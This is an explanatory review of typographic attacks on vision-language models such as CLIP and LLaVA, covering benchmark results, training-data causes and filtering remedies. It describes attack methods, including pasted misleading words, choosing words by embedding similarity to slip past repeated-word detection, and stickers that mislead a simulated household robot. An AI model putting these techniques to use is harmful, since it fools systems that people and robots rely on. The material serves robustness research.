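# When written words override the picture: typographic and text–image conflict in vision-language models

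## What happens when words in a picture contradict the picture

A vision-language model is an AI system that learns from pictures and text together and can then label an image or answer questions about it. Such models often judge a picture by the words that appear in it. The best-known example comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a study of OpenAI's image-recognition model CLIP. The researchers put false labels on ordinary objects and ran photographs of them through the model. CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple correctly, but when the apple had a piece of paper reading "iPod" stuck to it, CLIP classified it as an iPod with near certainty.

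OpenAI named the trick a *typographic attack* when it announced the finding in March 2021, and noted that it requires only pen and paper. The words can also be added digitally. When Goh and colleagues overlaid "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The added text doesn't have to name the wrong answer. The string "$$$" could make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank, because it contains a unit that responds both to pictures of piggy banks and to written signs of money. Text that exists only as pixels in the image is called *rendered text*, and text that a user enters alongside the image is *typed text*.

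A person looking at the photograph would still see an apple, not a music player. Why and when these models follow the written word instead depends partly on how they get from an image to a label.

### How CLIP picks a label

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the two lists have the same length so that a program can compare them. OpenAI trained the pair on about 400 million images with their captions from the internet. Training goes in batches. For a batch of N images and their N captions, the program computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives N² numbers, of which only N belong to true pairs. The training objective, a *contrastive loss*, is a penalty that shrinks as each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other N − 1, and as each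 caption scores higher with its own image than with the rest. For image i, with sᵢⱼ as its similarity to caption j and τ as a scale that the model learns, the penalty is

−log [ exp(τ · sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) ]

and the same expression, with images and captions swapped, applies to each caption. SigLIP, a later family of models from Google, replaces this competition within the batch with a separate yes-or-no judgement on each pair, but the aim is the same.

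The penalty does not distinguish objects from words. If the caption of a street photograph repeats the name on a shop sign, the letters on the sign help greatly in matching the photograph to its caption, so training strengthens whatever in the image encoder detects them.

Once trained, the model can sort images into categories that nobody trained it to recognise. This is *zero-shot classification*. The user writes a caption for each candidate label, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and the model embeds them all. The similarity between image I and caption T is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings f(I) and g(T):

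s(I, T) = f(I) · g(T) / ( ‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖ )

It runs from −1 to 1. A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 100%, after multiplying each by the learned scale, which in CLIP is about 100:

p(Tₖ | I) = exp(100 · s(I, Tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(100 · s(I, Tⱼ))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a photograph of a plain apple has a similarity of 0.26 to the apple caption and 0.24 to the iPod caption. The gap of 0.02 becomes 2 after scaling, and e² is about 7.4, so the odds are 7.4 to 1 and the apple gets about 88%. Now suppose that the paper label moves the two similarities to 0.25 and 0.28. The gap is now 0.03 in favor of the iPod, so the odds are about 20 to 1 and the answer is "iPod" at about 95%, even though the similarity to the apple caption has hardly changed. Each additional 0.01 in the gap multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a modest shift in the embedding is enough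 to make the model confidently wrong about an image it had confidently classified correctly.

Real outputs are consistent with this. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of photographs of objects with misleading handwritten notes beside them. In one example, a clock with a note reading "taxi" is scored as 87.6% taxi and 12.4% clock, which at a scale of 100 is a similarity gap of just under 0.02. A long list of labels can make a model easier to mislead, because similar labels split the probability. In Goh and colleagues' experiments, the top labels for a clean photograph of a chihuahua were "Chihuahua" at 17.5% and "Miniature Pinscher" at 14.3%. With the word "pizza" overlaid, "pizza" got 83.7%.

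The apple result is also limited as evidence because the softmax has to distribute 100% of the probability among the captions on offer, and none of them described an apple with a paper label on it. Rohin Shah therefore cautioned in 2021, in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, against saying that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod". The embedding might well represent both the fruit and the note, even though the list of labels forces a choice between them. In a follow-up, Shah shared demonstrations, which the writer Gwern Branwen had pointed out, that better-worded captions greatly reduce the error. Shah's point about the embedding is fair, but a classifier with a fixed list of labels can still return the wrong one, and it remains unclear why a forced choice between apple and iPod should favor the note.

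### How a chat model arrives at an answer

A chat model answers in free text instead of choosing from a list. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) describes the prevalent design. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and produces roughly one vector per patch. A connector, often just a small network of one or two layers, converts those vectors to the size that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the image vectors and the vectors for the words in the user's question as a single sequence. It generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the image, the question and the answer so far. In Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open chat models from Alibaba, the patch vectors enter the language model's input like the vector for any other token, according to the summary in *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

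This gives a chat model an opportunity that CLIP lacks. CLIP compresses the whole image into one embedding before comparing it with any caption, so the same few hundred numbers must represent both the apple and the letters. A chat model keeps vectors for different parts of the image and processes them together with the question. If a user asks what the object is, or what the paper says, the language model can in principle draw on different patches for each answer.

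The image encoder inside a chat model is very often CLIP or a close relative. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular encoders. Qwen2.5-VL's developers first trained its encoder with a CLIP-style objective, then trained the encoder, connector and language model together on answering questions about images. If the first stage teaches the encoder to produce strong features for letters, the language model receives those features unless the later training weakens them.

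Westerhoff and colleagues' results suggest that both the image encoder and the language model affect how well a system resists misleading words. All the LLaVA chat models they tested contain the same OpenAI image encoder. Used on its own as a classifier, that encoder named 99% of the objects correctly without the misleading words and 34% with them. With the words present, LLaVA 1.6 got 58% right with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. The 13-billion version did no better than the smallest, so size alone does not explain the results. The tests also differed, since the encoder had to match the image to one of two captions while the chat models had to answer (a) or (b) to a typed question. But the gap between 58% and 85% cannot come from the encoder, which was the same in both models.

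### The Stroop task and the measures it supplies

Psychologists have long studied words that contradict what people see, using an experiment that goes back to Stroop's *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935). Participants look at colour words printed in coloured ink and have to name the ink colour as fast as they can, ignoring the word. In the usual terms, given by Hershman, Keha and colleagues (2026) in *Irrelevant Task Difficulty Modulates the Emergence of Task Conflict*, an item is *congruent* if word and ink agree (BLUE in blue ink), *incongruent* if they disagree (RED in blue ink), and *neutral* if there is no colour word, as with TABLE or a row of symbols. People typically respond slowest to incongruent items and fastest to congruent ones. MacLeod concludes in *The Stroop Effect*, an encyclopedia entry, that people cannot ignore the word even when told to.

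The *congruency effect* is the loss of speed or accuracy on incongruent items compared with congruent ones. In one experiment in *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* (2022), participants who used no special strategy averaged 791 milliseconds on incongruent items and 661 on congruent ones, an effect of 130 milliseconds. They averaged 712 on neutral items, so contradicting words slowed responses by 79 milliseconds and agreeing words sped them up by 51.

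Reaction time is usually not worth measuring in a model. CLIP does the same amount of computation for every image and, as Goh and colleagues put it, can't slow down to compensate for a harder item. It makes mistakes instead, so the congruency effect for models is normally a difference in accuracy. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave CLIP images of colour words in coloured ink and had it match each one to a caption naming the ink colour. Its accuracy was at ceiling on congruent items and about 20% on incongruent ones, a congruency effect of roughly 80 percentage points.

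The choice of baseline matters because a word that agrees with the picture can raise accuracy. In *Pixels still beat text* (2021), Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten stickers with the correct class name onto the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Westerhoff and colleagues measure the drop in accuracy relative to photographs in which they covered the writing with the note's own colour. This is a good neutral baseline because the piece of paper stays in the picture and only the word disappears. However, it leaves out the gain from a correct label, so the drop is not quite a congruency effect.

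Rendered text strongly influences CLIP but can be overridden. Even with Fort's correct sticker in place, pixel changes too small for a person to notice could flip CLIP's answer. A new sticker flipped it back, and another round of pixel changes flipped it again, so the answer depended on which came last.

Research on deliberate attacks mostly reports an *attack success rate*, the share of images whose predicted label becomes the one that the added text names. The rate depends on how a study defines success. Goh and colleagues counted a success when the target category ranked first among all the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and excluded images that the classifier had already given that label before the text was added. Under this rule, an attack can succeed on an image that the classifier had already mislabelled, and it fails if the word changes a correct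 answer to some third category. In a test with only two possible answers, the object and the written word, every error is a choice of the word. The word is easier to choose in that test because it has only one competitor, so rates from the two designs are not directly comparable.

### Three conflicts that go by similar names

The apple and clock examples are conflicts between **rendered text and an object**, which both reach the model through the image encoder, from different parts of the same picture. The question normally has a correct answer because it is about the object, which would still be there if the note were cut out of the photograph.

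Cutting out the word does not work when **a colour word contradicts its ink**, as in the Stroop task, because a model has to find the colour in the same pixels that spell the wrong answer. Teker and colleagues varied the size, weight and contrast of the letters, and CLIP had difficulty identifying the ink colour until the word became unreadable. When they replaced the colour words with scrambled letters in the same font, size, position and ink, CLIP named the ink correctly about 78% of the time. So the difficulty comes largely from what the letters spell, and much less from the coloured lettering itself.

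In the remaining case, **typed text contradicts an image**. For example, a user asks a chat model what colour the sky is and supplies a photograph of a clear blue sky with a passage describing an overcast grey one. The passage never goes through the image encoder. This conflict can't arise when CLIP is used as a classifier, because the only typed text it receives is the list of candidate answers. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten chat models with passages that matched the image, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. They compared each model's answers from the image alone, from the passage alone and from both together. Among cases where the first two answers differed and the model kept one of them when given both, the *text preference ratio* is the share in which it kept the passage's answer. With contradicting passages and everyday photographs, the ratio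 ranged from just under 10% for Claude Sonnet to 86% for the smallest LLaVA-NeXT model. They call the pattern "blind faith in text".

Later work suggests that models' trust in text is less blind than it seemed. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) blurred the image or randomly replaced words in the passage to varying degrees, and measured which source four open chat models preferred. Preference shifted gradually towards the less damaged source, but it also depended on the material. With both sources intact, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the image for questions about scanned documents and the passage for questions about real-world scenes. A mild blur was enough to reverse its preference on the documents.

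Whether typed words override the picture, then, depends partly on whether they are the clearer evidence. The experiment does not transfer easily to the labelled apple, because blurring a photograph of the apple also blurs its label, and the fine strokes of handwriting are likely to disappear before the outline of the fruit does.

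## How often written words mislead CLIP-style classifiers

The labelled apple is a single photograph taken by people looking for a failure. In tests on larger sets of images, written words hardly affect some models, but at the other extreme a word fools the model nearly every time. How often words mislead a model depends on the word, the model and the size of the writing.

### The first counts

OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* automated the attack because making labels by hand doesn't scale. A program pasted a piece of text in the same font at the same eight places on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, changing 7 to 8% of the pixels. The model, a mid-sized CLIP, correctly classified 74.2% of the clean photographs among ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

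The model classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers when "trash" was pasted on them. With "shark", it classified 62.2% as great white sharks; with "meow", 46.5% as Siamese cats; and with "$$$", 36.4% as piggy banks. None of these texts is the full name of its category, so the model was not simply matching letters to a label.

The four texts don't represent words in general, because the researchers chose them for their strong effect on the model. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by searching CLIP's units for ones that react strongly to writing, and "shark" by trying ImageNet's short category names and keeping those that worked. The rates therefore show how often someone who has studied the model can mislead it.

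The success rates come from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on CLIP's image features without any captions. Because the probe doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, the pasted word must cause the error by changing the features that the image encoder produces.

Goh and colleagues considered the results competitive with those of *adversarial patches*, although the patches had been tested on a different model. Adversarial patches are printed stickers whose pattern a computer optimises to make a classifier give a chosen label. Written words mislead only models that have learned to read, but the attacker needs no access to the model.

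### Photographs with a matched control

Pasted lettering is easy to control, but a real note may be crumpled, badly lit or at an angle to the camera. Photographs of real misleading notes used to be scarce. One early collection had 180 images with eight words, and the largest, RTA-100, had 1,000 images covering 100 objects and 100 words. The SCAM collection, which Westerhoff and colleagues published in its final form in March 2026, has 1,162 photographs showing 660 kinds of object and 206 words. Nine people took them with nine different smartphones, in places such as homes and shops and near traffic signs. The words on the sticky notes are in English and unrelated to the objects. Some are everyday words, and others, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", would matter to a self-driving car.

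Each photograph has three versions. The original contains a handwritten word. NoSCAM, the control, covers the word, so bad light or a distracting piece of paper cannot explain a difference in a model's answers to the two. SynthSCAM puts the word back digitally, in Roboto and the original ink colour, and comparing it with the original shows how much the handwriting matters.

For each image, the classifier had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Westerhoff and colleagues put each name into 32 caption templates, such as "a photo of a …" and "a blurry photo of the …", and averaged the embeddings. Across 99 models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and digital words by 36.

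The drop varied widely between models. The largest was 67 percentage points, for the biggest of OpenAI's CLIP models built on a ResNet, an older type of image network. It chose correctly for 99% of the photographs with the writing covered and 32% with it visible. Guessing would give 50%, so the model chose the written word about twice as often as the object. A dozen models lost nothing on average, but they scored below 90% even on the clean photographs. Leaving them out raises the average drop to about 30 points.

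Digitally pasted words are a good guide to which images are vulnerable, but they overstate how often a real handwritten note would mislead a classifier. In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, the handwritten word misled models that scored above 90% on the clean photographs on about 359 of the 1,162 photographs, and the digital word misled them on about 495. The digital word also worked in 95% of the cases where the handwritten one did, but nearly a third of the digital successes disappeared when the same word was handwritten. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words are just as effective as handwritten ones and can stand in for them in research, which is a stronger claim than their counts support.

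### Why some models resist better than others

The table gives accuracy on the three versions for eight of the 99 models. ViT stands for *vision transformer*, a network that cuts the image into square patches, and the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels. ViT-B is the base size. CommonPool, DataComp and LAION-2B are open collections of captioned web images, and WebLI is Google's own.

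| Image encoder | Training data | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp, 128 million samples | 89.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp, 13 billion samples | 98.9% | 79.3% | 64.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | CommonPool, filtered with CLIP | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
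| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| ViT-B/16 SigLIP | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| ResNet-50x64 | OpenAI's collection | 99.0% | 32.0% | 31.8% |

The first two rows show the same architecture after different amounts of training. With 128 million samples, the model was mediocre at naming objects, and the notes made little difference to its accuracy. With 13 billion, it was nearly perfect on the clean photographs, but the handwriting lowered its accuracy by almost 20 points. Similarly, training a ViT-B/16 on 13 billion DataComp samples instead of one billion raised its clean accuracy slightly but lowered its accuracy on photographs with handwritten notes from 80% to 68%. This is probably because models learn to recognise common objects fairly early and keep getting better at reading.

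The choice of training images matters at least as much. The two CommonPool rows start from the same pool of web images and use the same number of training samples, but only one was filtered. Builders of training sets often use an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its image, and discard the poor matches. Filtering CommonPool this way with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lowered the resulting model's accuracy on the handwritten notes by 17 points. OpenAI's model is among the most easily misled (40% on the same photographs), and Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the filter passes on its weakness. Other filters, which kept pairs whose captions or images overlapped with ImageNet's categories, gave the best results of any ViT-B/16, at 91 to 92%. The architecture doesn't make a large drop inevitable, since the same network can score from 40% to 92% depending on its training.

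Patch size also seems to matter. Westerhoff and colleagues report that models with smaller patches are generally easier to mislead. The cleanest comparison is between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which their full results cover for six large training sets. The version with 32-pixel patches did better on five of them, by 6 to 21 points, and about 5 points worse on LAION-400M. A plausible reason is that smaller patches preserve more detail. An image 224 pixels wide gives 49 patches of 32 pixels or 196 patches of 16, and fine pen strokes are less likely to blur in the smaller ones. But if detail were the only factor, larger input images should also make models easier to mislead, and the results on that are mixed. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 40% to 34% when the image width went from 224 to 336 pixels, whereas SigLIP's ViT-B/16 rose from 81% to 86% between 224 and 512.

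SigLIP models resist written words better than CLIP models do, though it is unclear how much of this comes from SigLIP's training objective. Google's SigLIP models scored between 81% and 90% on the handwritten notes, but Google also trained them on its own data. To hold the data fixed, Westerhoff and colleagues compared two SigLIP and two CLIP models trained on the same captions, which averaged 76% and 69% respectively. Almost all of that gap comes from the larger pair, which scored 74% and 61%, while the smaller models were within about a point of each other.

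The number of parameters did not predict the drop. OpenAI's models did worse than the rest at every size, which again points to training data.

### What makes a word effective

Size is the most obvious factor. On SCAM, the average accuracy of the 99 models falls as the sticky note takes up more of the picture. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between covered and uncovered writing, because SCAM doesn't show the same object with both a small note and a large one, and larger notes may also go with smaller or less central objects. Legibility probably matters too, since neat digital letters reduced accuracy by 10 points more than handwriting in the same spot and ink colour. Position is harder to judge, because Goh and colleagues pasted their text at eight fixed places and SCAM's notes always lie beside the object, so neither test varies position by itself.

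The choice of word has a larger effect than one might guess from the OpenAI figures. In *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025) started with 30,940 ImageNet photographs that an open ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-2B, classified correctly, so that any error after adding a word would be due to the added text. They pasted each of the 579 single-word ImageNet category names on every photograph, in yellow, at eight fixed places as Goh and colleagues had done, which produced nearly 18 million attacked images.

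Success rates varied widely from word to word. Wang and colleagues classed a word as highly effective if it moved more than 20% of the photographs into its own category, and as minimally effective if it moved fewer than 5%. By that standard, even OpenAI's "$$$", at 36%, was highly effective. Part of the difference comes from the models, however. On SCAM's handwritten notes, the ResNet that OpenAI had attacked scored 33%, while a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B scored 75%.

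The attack was also less likely to change the answer for photographs where the model had initially given the correct label more probability. For weak, medium and strong words alike, attacks succeeded more often when the photograph's embedding had a higher cosine similarity to the word's. Some of this follows from how the classifier works, since a label whose score is already close to the top one needs only a small increase to overtake it. The finding could hold even if the model read related words no better than unrelated ones.

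Wang and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could use this when submitting many images to a system that would detect repeated words, so each word could appear only once. They matched 579 photographs, each from a different category, one to one with the 579 words. Giving each photograph the most similar word still available raised the success rate by 21% over random matching. Saving the generally strongest words for the photographs that the model classified with the most confidence did little better than random matching. When words could repeat up to ten times, the strong-word strategy improved faster, but matching by similarity still worked better.

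Some of the matches make sense to a person. A photograph of a dragonfly was matched with "lycaenid", a family of butterflies, and a baseball with "ballplayer". Others, such as a pizza with "sidewinder", a kind of snake, do not, so CLIP's embedding space evidently has its own oddities. The words still misled InstructBLIP, a chat model with a CLIP-like image encoder, when it had to choose between the object and the word. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 39% with the matched words and from 62% to 49% with random ones.

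The words in SCAM are deliberately unrelated to the objects beside them. A related word on a note of the same size could probably mislead classifiers more often, so SCAM's averages may understate the risk.

### Newer encoders

SCAM covers the first generation of SigLIP but not SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* and found that SigLIP 2 was more accurate than CLIP on nearly every kind of difficult image they tried, including those with misleading words. They suggest that more varied training data may be the reason, but they did not test this.

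The audit's more surprising result was that "robust CLIP" models did worse than ordinary CLIP on the RTA-100 photographs, getting only 31.6% right. Researchers had fine-tuned these models to withstand tiny, deliberately chosen pixel changes. This training evidently does not teach a model to ignore written words, and it may even make the model more easily misled by them, though the audit doesn't show why.

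Written words can also mislead SigLIP 2. Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, pasted the name of a wrong category in the middle of ImageNet photographs, and SigLIP 2 classified 48.3% of them correctly. In a related test that scored the model on naming the written category, it did so for 10.5% of the images. If the two sets of images are comparable, roughly four in ten answers named neither the object nor the word. Some of those photographs would have been too hard for the model anyway, and in others the label may have hidden part of the object. Without a blank label as a control, we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy comes from reading the word. The 48.3% is also not directly comparable with SCAM's figures, because the model had only two options there.

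The original CLIP models remain vulnerable to misleading written words. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues tested five CLIP variants, and such words still reduced the accuracy of all five.

### From a wrong label to a wrong grasp

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested whether CLIP's labelling errors would affect the actions of a simulated household robot that had to find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The robot's standard software recognises objects with a detector called DETIC, which the researchers say is not affected by written words, so they added CLIP. Whenever the similarity between the typed instruction and the image of a detected object was above 0.28, CLIP's judgement replaced the detector's. In trials without stickers, the right object scored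 0.28 to 0.30 and the others 0.17 to 0.25, a gap of as little as 0.03.

To attack the robot, the researchers put a sticker with the name of the requested object on a surface where the robot would come across it before reaching the object itself.

In 1,199 test runs without stickers, the robot completed the whole task 10 times and failed only at putting the object down another 49 times. Iranmanesh and Liu used only these 59 runs, since a failure in the others might have had nothing to do with the sticker. With the sticker present, the robot took the wrong object in 40 of the 59 (67.8%). It delivered the wrong object to the destination in seven of those, and in the other 33 it carried the object there but failed to put it down, as it had without the sticker.

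In 37 of the 40 cases where the robot took the wrong thing, it took the sticker itself, mistaking a written name for the object it names. In the other three, which are closer to the labelled apple, a sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, the image of the knife included the writing in the background, and the robot took the knife. In the 19 runs where the attack failed, the sticker's score never reached 0.28, which the researchers attributed to the viewing angle, objects in the way, or the detector's cropping. That fits the evidence that legibility matters, although they did not vary these conditions deliberately.

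The robot stores each label in a three-dimensional map of the home and plans from that map, so a single misreading by the classifier can determine the rest of a run. In several runs, the robot registered the sticker, kept exploring for several seconds, and then came back to pick it up because of the stored label.

The 67.8% rate is for the researchers' own design, with a sticker placed to be seen first, in a simulator that doesn't model the physics of gripping. They had no runs with a blank sticker, so they lack the kind of control that SCAM provides. To check that the weakness was not peculiar to their design, they also misled EmbCLIP, an existing agent built on CLIP, but it can only navigate, not pick things up. They suggest, among other remedies, running the classifier again just before the robot grasps anything. But the sticker was still in view at that moment, so the same CLIP model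 might well give the same answer.

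## How captioned web images teach models to read

CLIP learned to read by matching images to captions, without any training aimed at reading. This worked because many web captions repeat words that are visible in the image. For example, one of the roughly two billion images in LAION-2B has the caption "Flute is my super power Tote Bag". A model has to pick that caption out of a batch that may contain tens of thousands. Recognising the bag narrows the choice to captions about bags, but the slogan printed on it probably appears in only one. The same shortcut works for book covers, posters and packaging.

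In *Less is More*, a study from Apple, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found signs of this shortcut in the penalty. They trained a CLIP model on 1.1 billion image–caption pairs, about 40% of which had text in the image. The model's penalty was clearly lower on ordinary batches than on batches of images without text, so pairs were easier to match when some images contained writing. A model trained only on images without text showed the opposite pattern.

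### How many captions repeat their images

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) counted the *parrot captions* in LAION-2B, their term for captions that repeat words visible in the image. They ran DeepSolo, a program that finds and transcribes writing in pictures, on nearly two billion images. A second program split each caption and transcription into words and calculated the share of the caption's words that also appeared in the transcription.

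DeepSolo found text in 54.6% of the images. Counting only exact matches, 15.4% of caption words appeared in the image. Including near matches, to allow for spelling mistakes in the transcription, raised the share to 30.5%. The often-quoted figure of 30% therefore depends on the looser count, which may include some coincidental resemblances. According to the paper's introduction, over 90% of captions share at least one word with their image, but its exact counts give only about a third of all captions, or 61% of those whose images contain text.

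A caption and its image can share words without the model relying on them, so Lin and colleagues painted over the text in images and measured the similarity again, using OpenAI's ViT-B/32. Before painting, images with text had an average similarity of 0.336 with their captions. Painting over only the words that the caption repeated lowered the average to 0.299. Painting over similar areas at random left it at 0.334, so damage to the picture explains very little of the drop. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100 before turning them into probabilities, so the 0.035 difference between the two treatments cuts the correct caption's odds against a rival with an unchanged score by a factor of more than 30. Some images scored higher without their text, for example when it was a watermark.

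The same dependence distorts CLIP similarity when researchers use it to grade generated images. *TikZero* (2025), a study of models that draw scientific figures from captions, recomputed the scores after redacting the text in the figures. Models that tended to copy the caption's words into the drawing kept 34–51% of their original scores, while most TikZero models kept 61–78%.

### What models learn from parrot captions

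Lin and colleagues tested whether parrot captions cause the reading skill by training new models on equal-sized subsets of LAION-2B. The table shows results for subsets of three million pairs. The ImageNet column gives the zero-shot accuracy of a CLIP model. The other two columns give results for BLIP, a related model that can answer questions, after further training on each task. TextVQA contains questions about writing in pictures, and VQAv2 contains questions about ordinary photographs.

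| Training pairs | ImageNet | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.1% | 15.4% | 71.1% |
| No text in any image | 16.2% | 13.7% | 71.2% |
| Text in every image | 5.2% | 19.1% | 68.9% |
| Text in every image, but captions repeat none of it | 13.2% | 14.0% | 71.1% |
| At least 30% of the caption's words are in the image | 2.9% | 19.3% | 67.4% |
| All of the caption's words are in the image | 1.3% | 18.5% | 66.2% |

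Training on images that contain text made BLIP better at reading and CLIP much worse at recognising objects. When the captions repeated none of the text in the images, CLIP did as well as when it was trained on a random sample, so text in the image did little harm by itself. The pattern was the same with 12 million pairs, where ImageNet accuracy was 31.4% after training on a random sample, 37.0% on images without text and 12.9% on images that all contained text. Part of the loss is probably because a subset full of book covers and slides contains fewer photographs of objects. Captions also get shorter as the share of words repeated from the image rises, which may be why more repetition did not keep improving the models' reading.

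Lin and colleagues then trained a CLIP model on a much larger set of 107 million LAION pairs, from which they had removed every image with detected text. They showed it single words on a blank background and measured the similarity between each image and the same word as typed text. The average was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP trained on LAION-2B. Similarities from separately trained models are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Their model reached 52.6% accuracy on ImageNet, against 63.3% for CLIP and 66.6% for OpenCLIP, but it was trained on far fewer images than either.

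Testing a model on words against a blank background measures how well it reads, but poorly predicts how easily a written note will mislead it about an object. OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 responded more strongly to isolated words than OpenAI's model of the same size, yet on SCAM's handwritten notes it named the object 75% of the time, compared with 61% for OpenAI's model.

### Why filtering with CLIP makes things worse

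LAION contains only image–caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored above about 0.28. If CLIP gives high scores to parrot captions, which repeat the text visible in an image, this filter will favour them. Evidence from Conceptual 12M, which was assembled using rules instead of CLIP scores, supports this. Lin and colleagues found text in 37% of its images, but only 6.2% of its caption words exactly matched text in the image. The two collections differ in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

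The image-caption pairs that CLIP scores highest can also be the worst training data. Lin and colleagues removed the text from images and measured how each pair's CLIP similarity changed. Pairs whose similarity fell by at least 0.3 had an average original score of 0.376, but a ViT-B trained on three million of them reached only 0.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose similarity rose had a lower average original score, 0.319, but a model trained on them reached 12.3%.

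Filtering with a model that learned to read from parrot captions, which repeat the text shown in an image, keeps more of them in the next model's training data. This would explain why filtering CommonPool with CLIP made the resulting ViT-B/16 easier to mislead with SCAM's handwritten notes. Westerhoff and colleagues report a similar effect for the larger ViT-L/14, which scored 74.7% after training on the unfiltered pool and 57.6% after training on the CLIP-filtered one.

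### Removing the text from the training data

Cao and colleagues tested whether removing text from the training images makes a model harder to mislead. They trained four versions of a ViT-B/16 for the same number of steps, one on all 1.1 billion pairs, one on a random 0.7 billion, one on the 0.7 billion pairs whose images had no detected text, and one on all the pairs with the text blurred. To test the models, they wrote the name of an easily confused category on each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

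| Training data | Clean ImageNet | With a misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All pairs, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| 0.7 billion pairs without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

The misleading word lowered the accuracy of the model trained without text by only two points, compared with 33 for the model trained on everything. The random sample rules out the smaller dataset as the reason. A ViT-L/14 improved similarly, from 41.5% to 74.6% on the images with misleading words. Blurring helped much less, perhaps because any words the text detector misses stay legible, whereas filtering discards an image if the detector finds even one word. The filtered models probably lose some ability to read, which Cao and colleagues accept because they would leave reading to a separate program.

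Deleting every image with text also throws away useful photographs. In *T-MARS* (2023), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tried to remove only the images that match their captions mainly because of the text in them. They first sorted 500 random LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7%, the text was the only part of the image related to the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the text and the picture were related to the caption.

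Their method covers the detected text with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, measures the similarity between the covered image and the original caption, and discards the lowest-scoring half of the pairs. The model then trains on the remaining images with their text intact. In the hand-sorted sample, this filtering removed 95 of the 103 images that matched their captions only through text, and kept 46 of the 96 whose text and picture both matched.

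A ResNet-50 trained after this filtering of 64 million LAION pairs reached 32.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 26.3% without filtering and 25.7% when the researchers kept the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores. Removing every image whose text overlapped with the caption gave 29.1%. These results support the idea that parrot captions use up training that could teach models about objects. They don't show whether the filtered models resist misleading words, because Maini and colleagues measured only ordinary recognition and retrieval.

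A smaller controlled experiment explains why it helps to keep some images that contain text. Maini and colleagues pasted captions onto photographs and onto unrelated pictures, then added each kind of image to a fixed training set. Images whose only link to the caption was the pasted text lowered accuracy about as much as mislabelled images did. Photographs of the object in the caption raised accuracy by similar amounts whether they had no text, unrelated text or a matching caption.

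### Repeated words or familiar labels

Written words could also gain influence without captions repeating them. Packages are labelled with their contents, and shop signs show what is for sale, so the word "bakery" often appears in the same photographs as bread. Even if the caption mentions only bread, the sign helps a model match the photograph to the caption, as a baker's apron would. On this account, the model treats a written word as one more feature that tends to go with an object.

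The two accounts are hard to separate because a caption that names an object often also repeats the words on the object's label. A wine bottle labelled "vintage" with the caption "vintage wine" fits both. Cao and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish between them, because they removed labelled objects along with book covers.

The better evidence comes from training on a subset in which every image contains text but no caption repeats it. Labels and signs still appear beside objects in these images, but BLIP scored only 14.0% on TextVQA, compared with 13.7% after training on images without text. It scored 19.3% when at least 30% of the words in each caption also appeared in the image. This suggests that models learn very little reading from text that captions don't repeat. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the idea that models learn to read from labels beside objects, though, because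 excluding captions that repeat words from the image also excludes many that name a labelled object.

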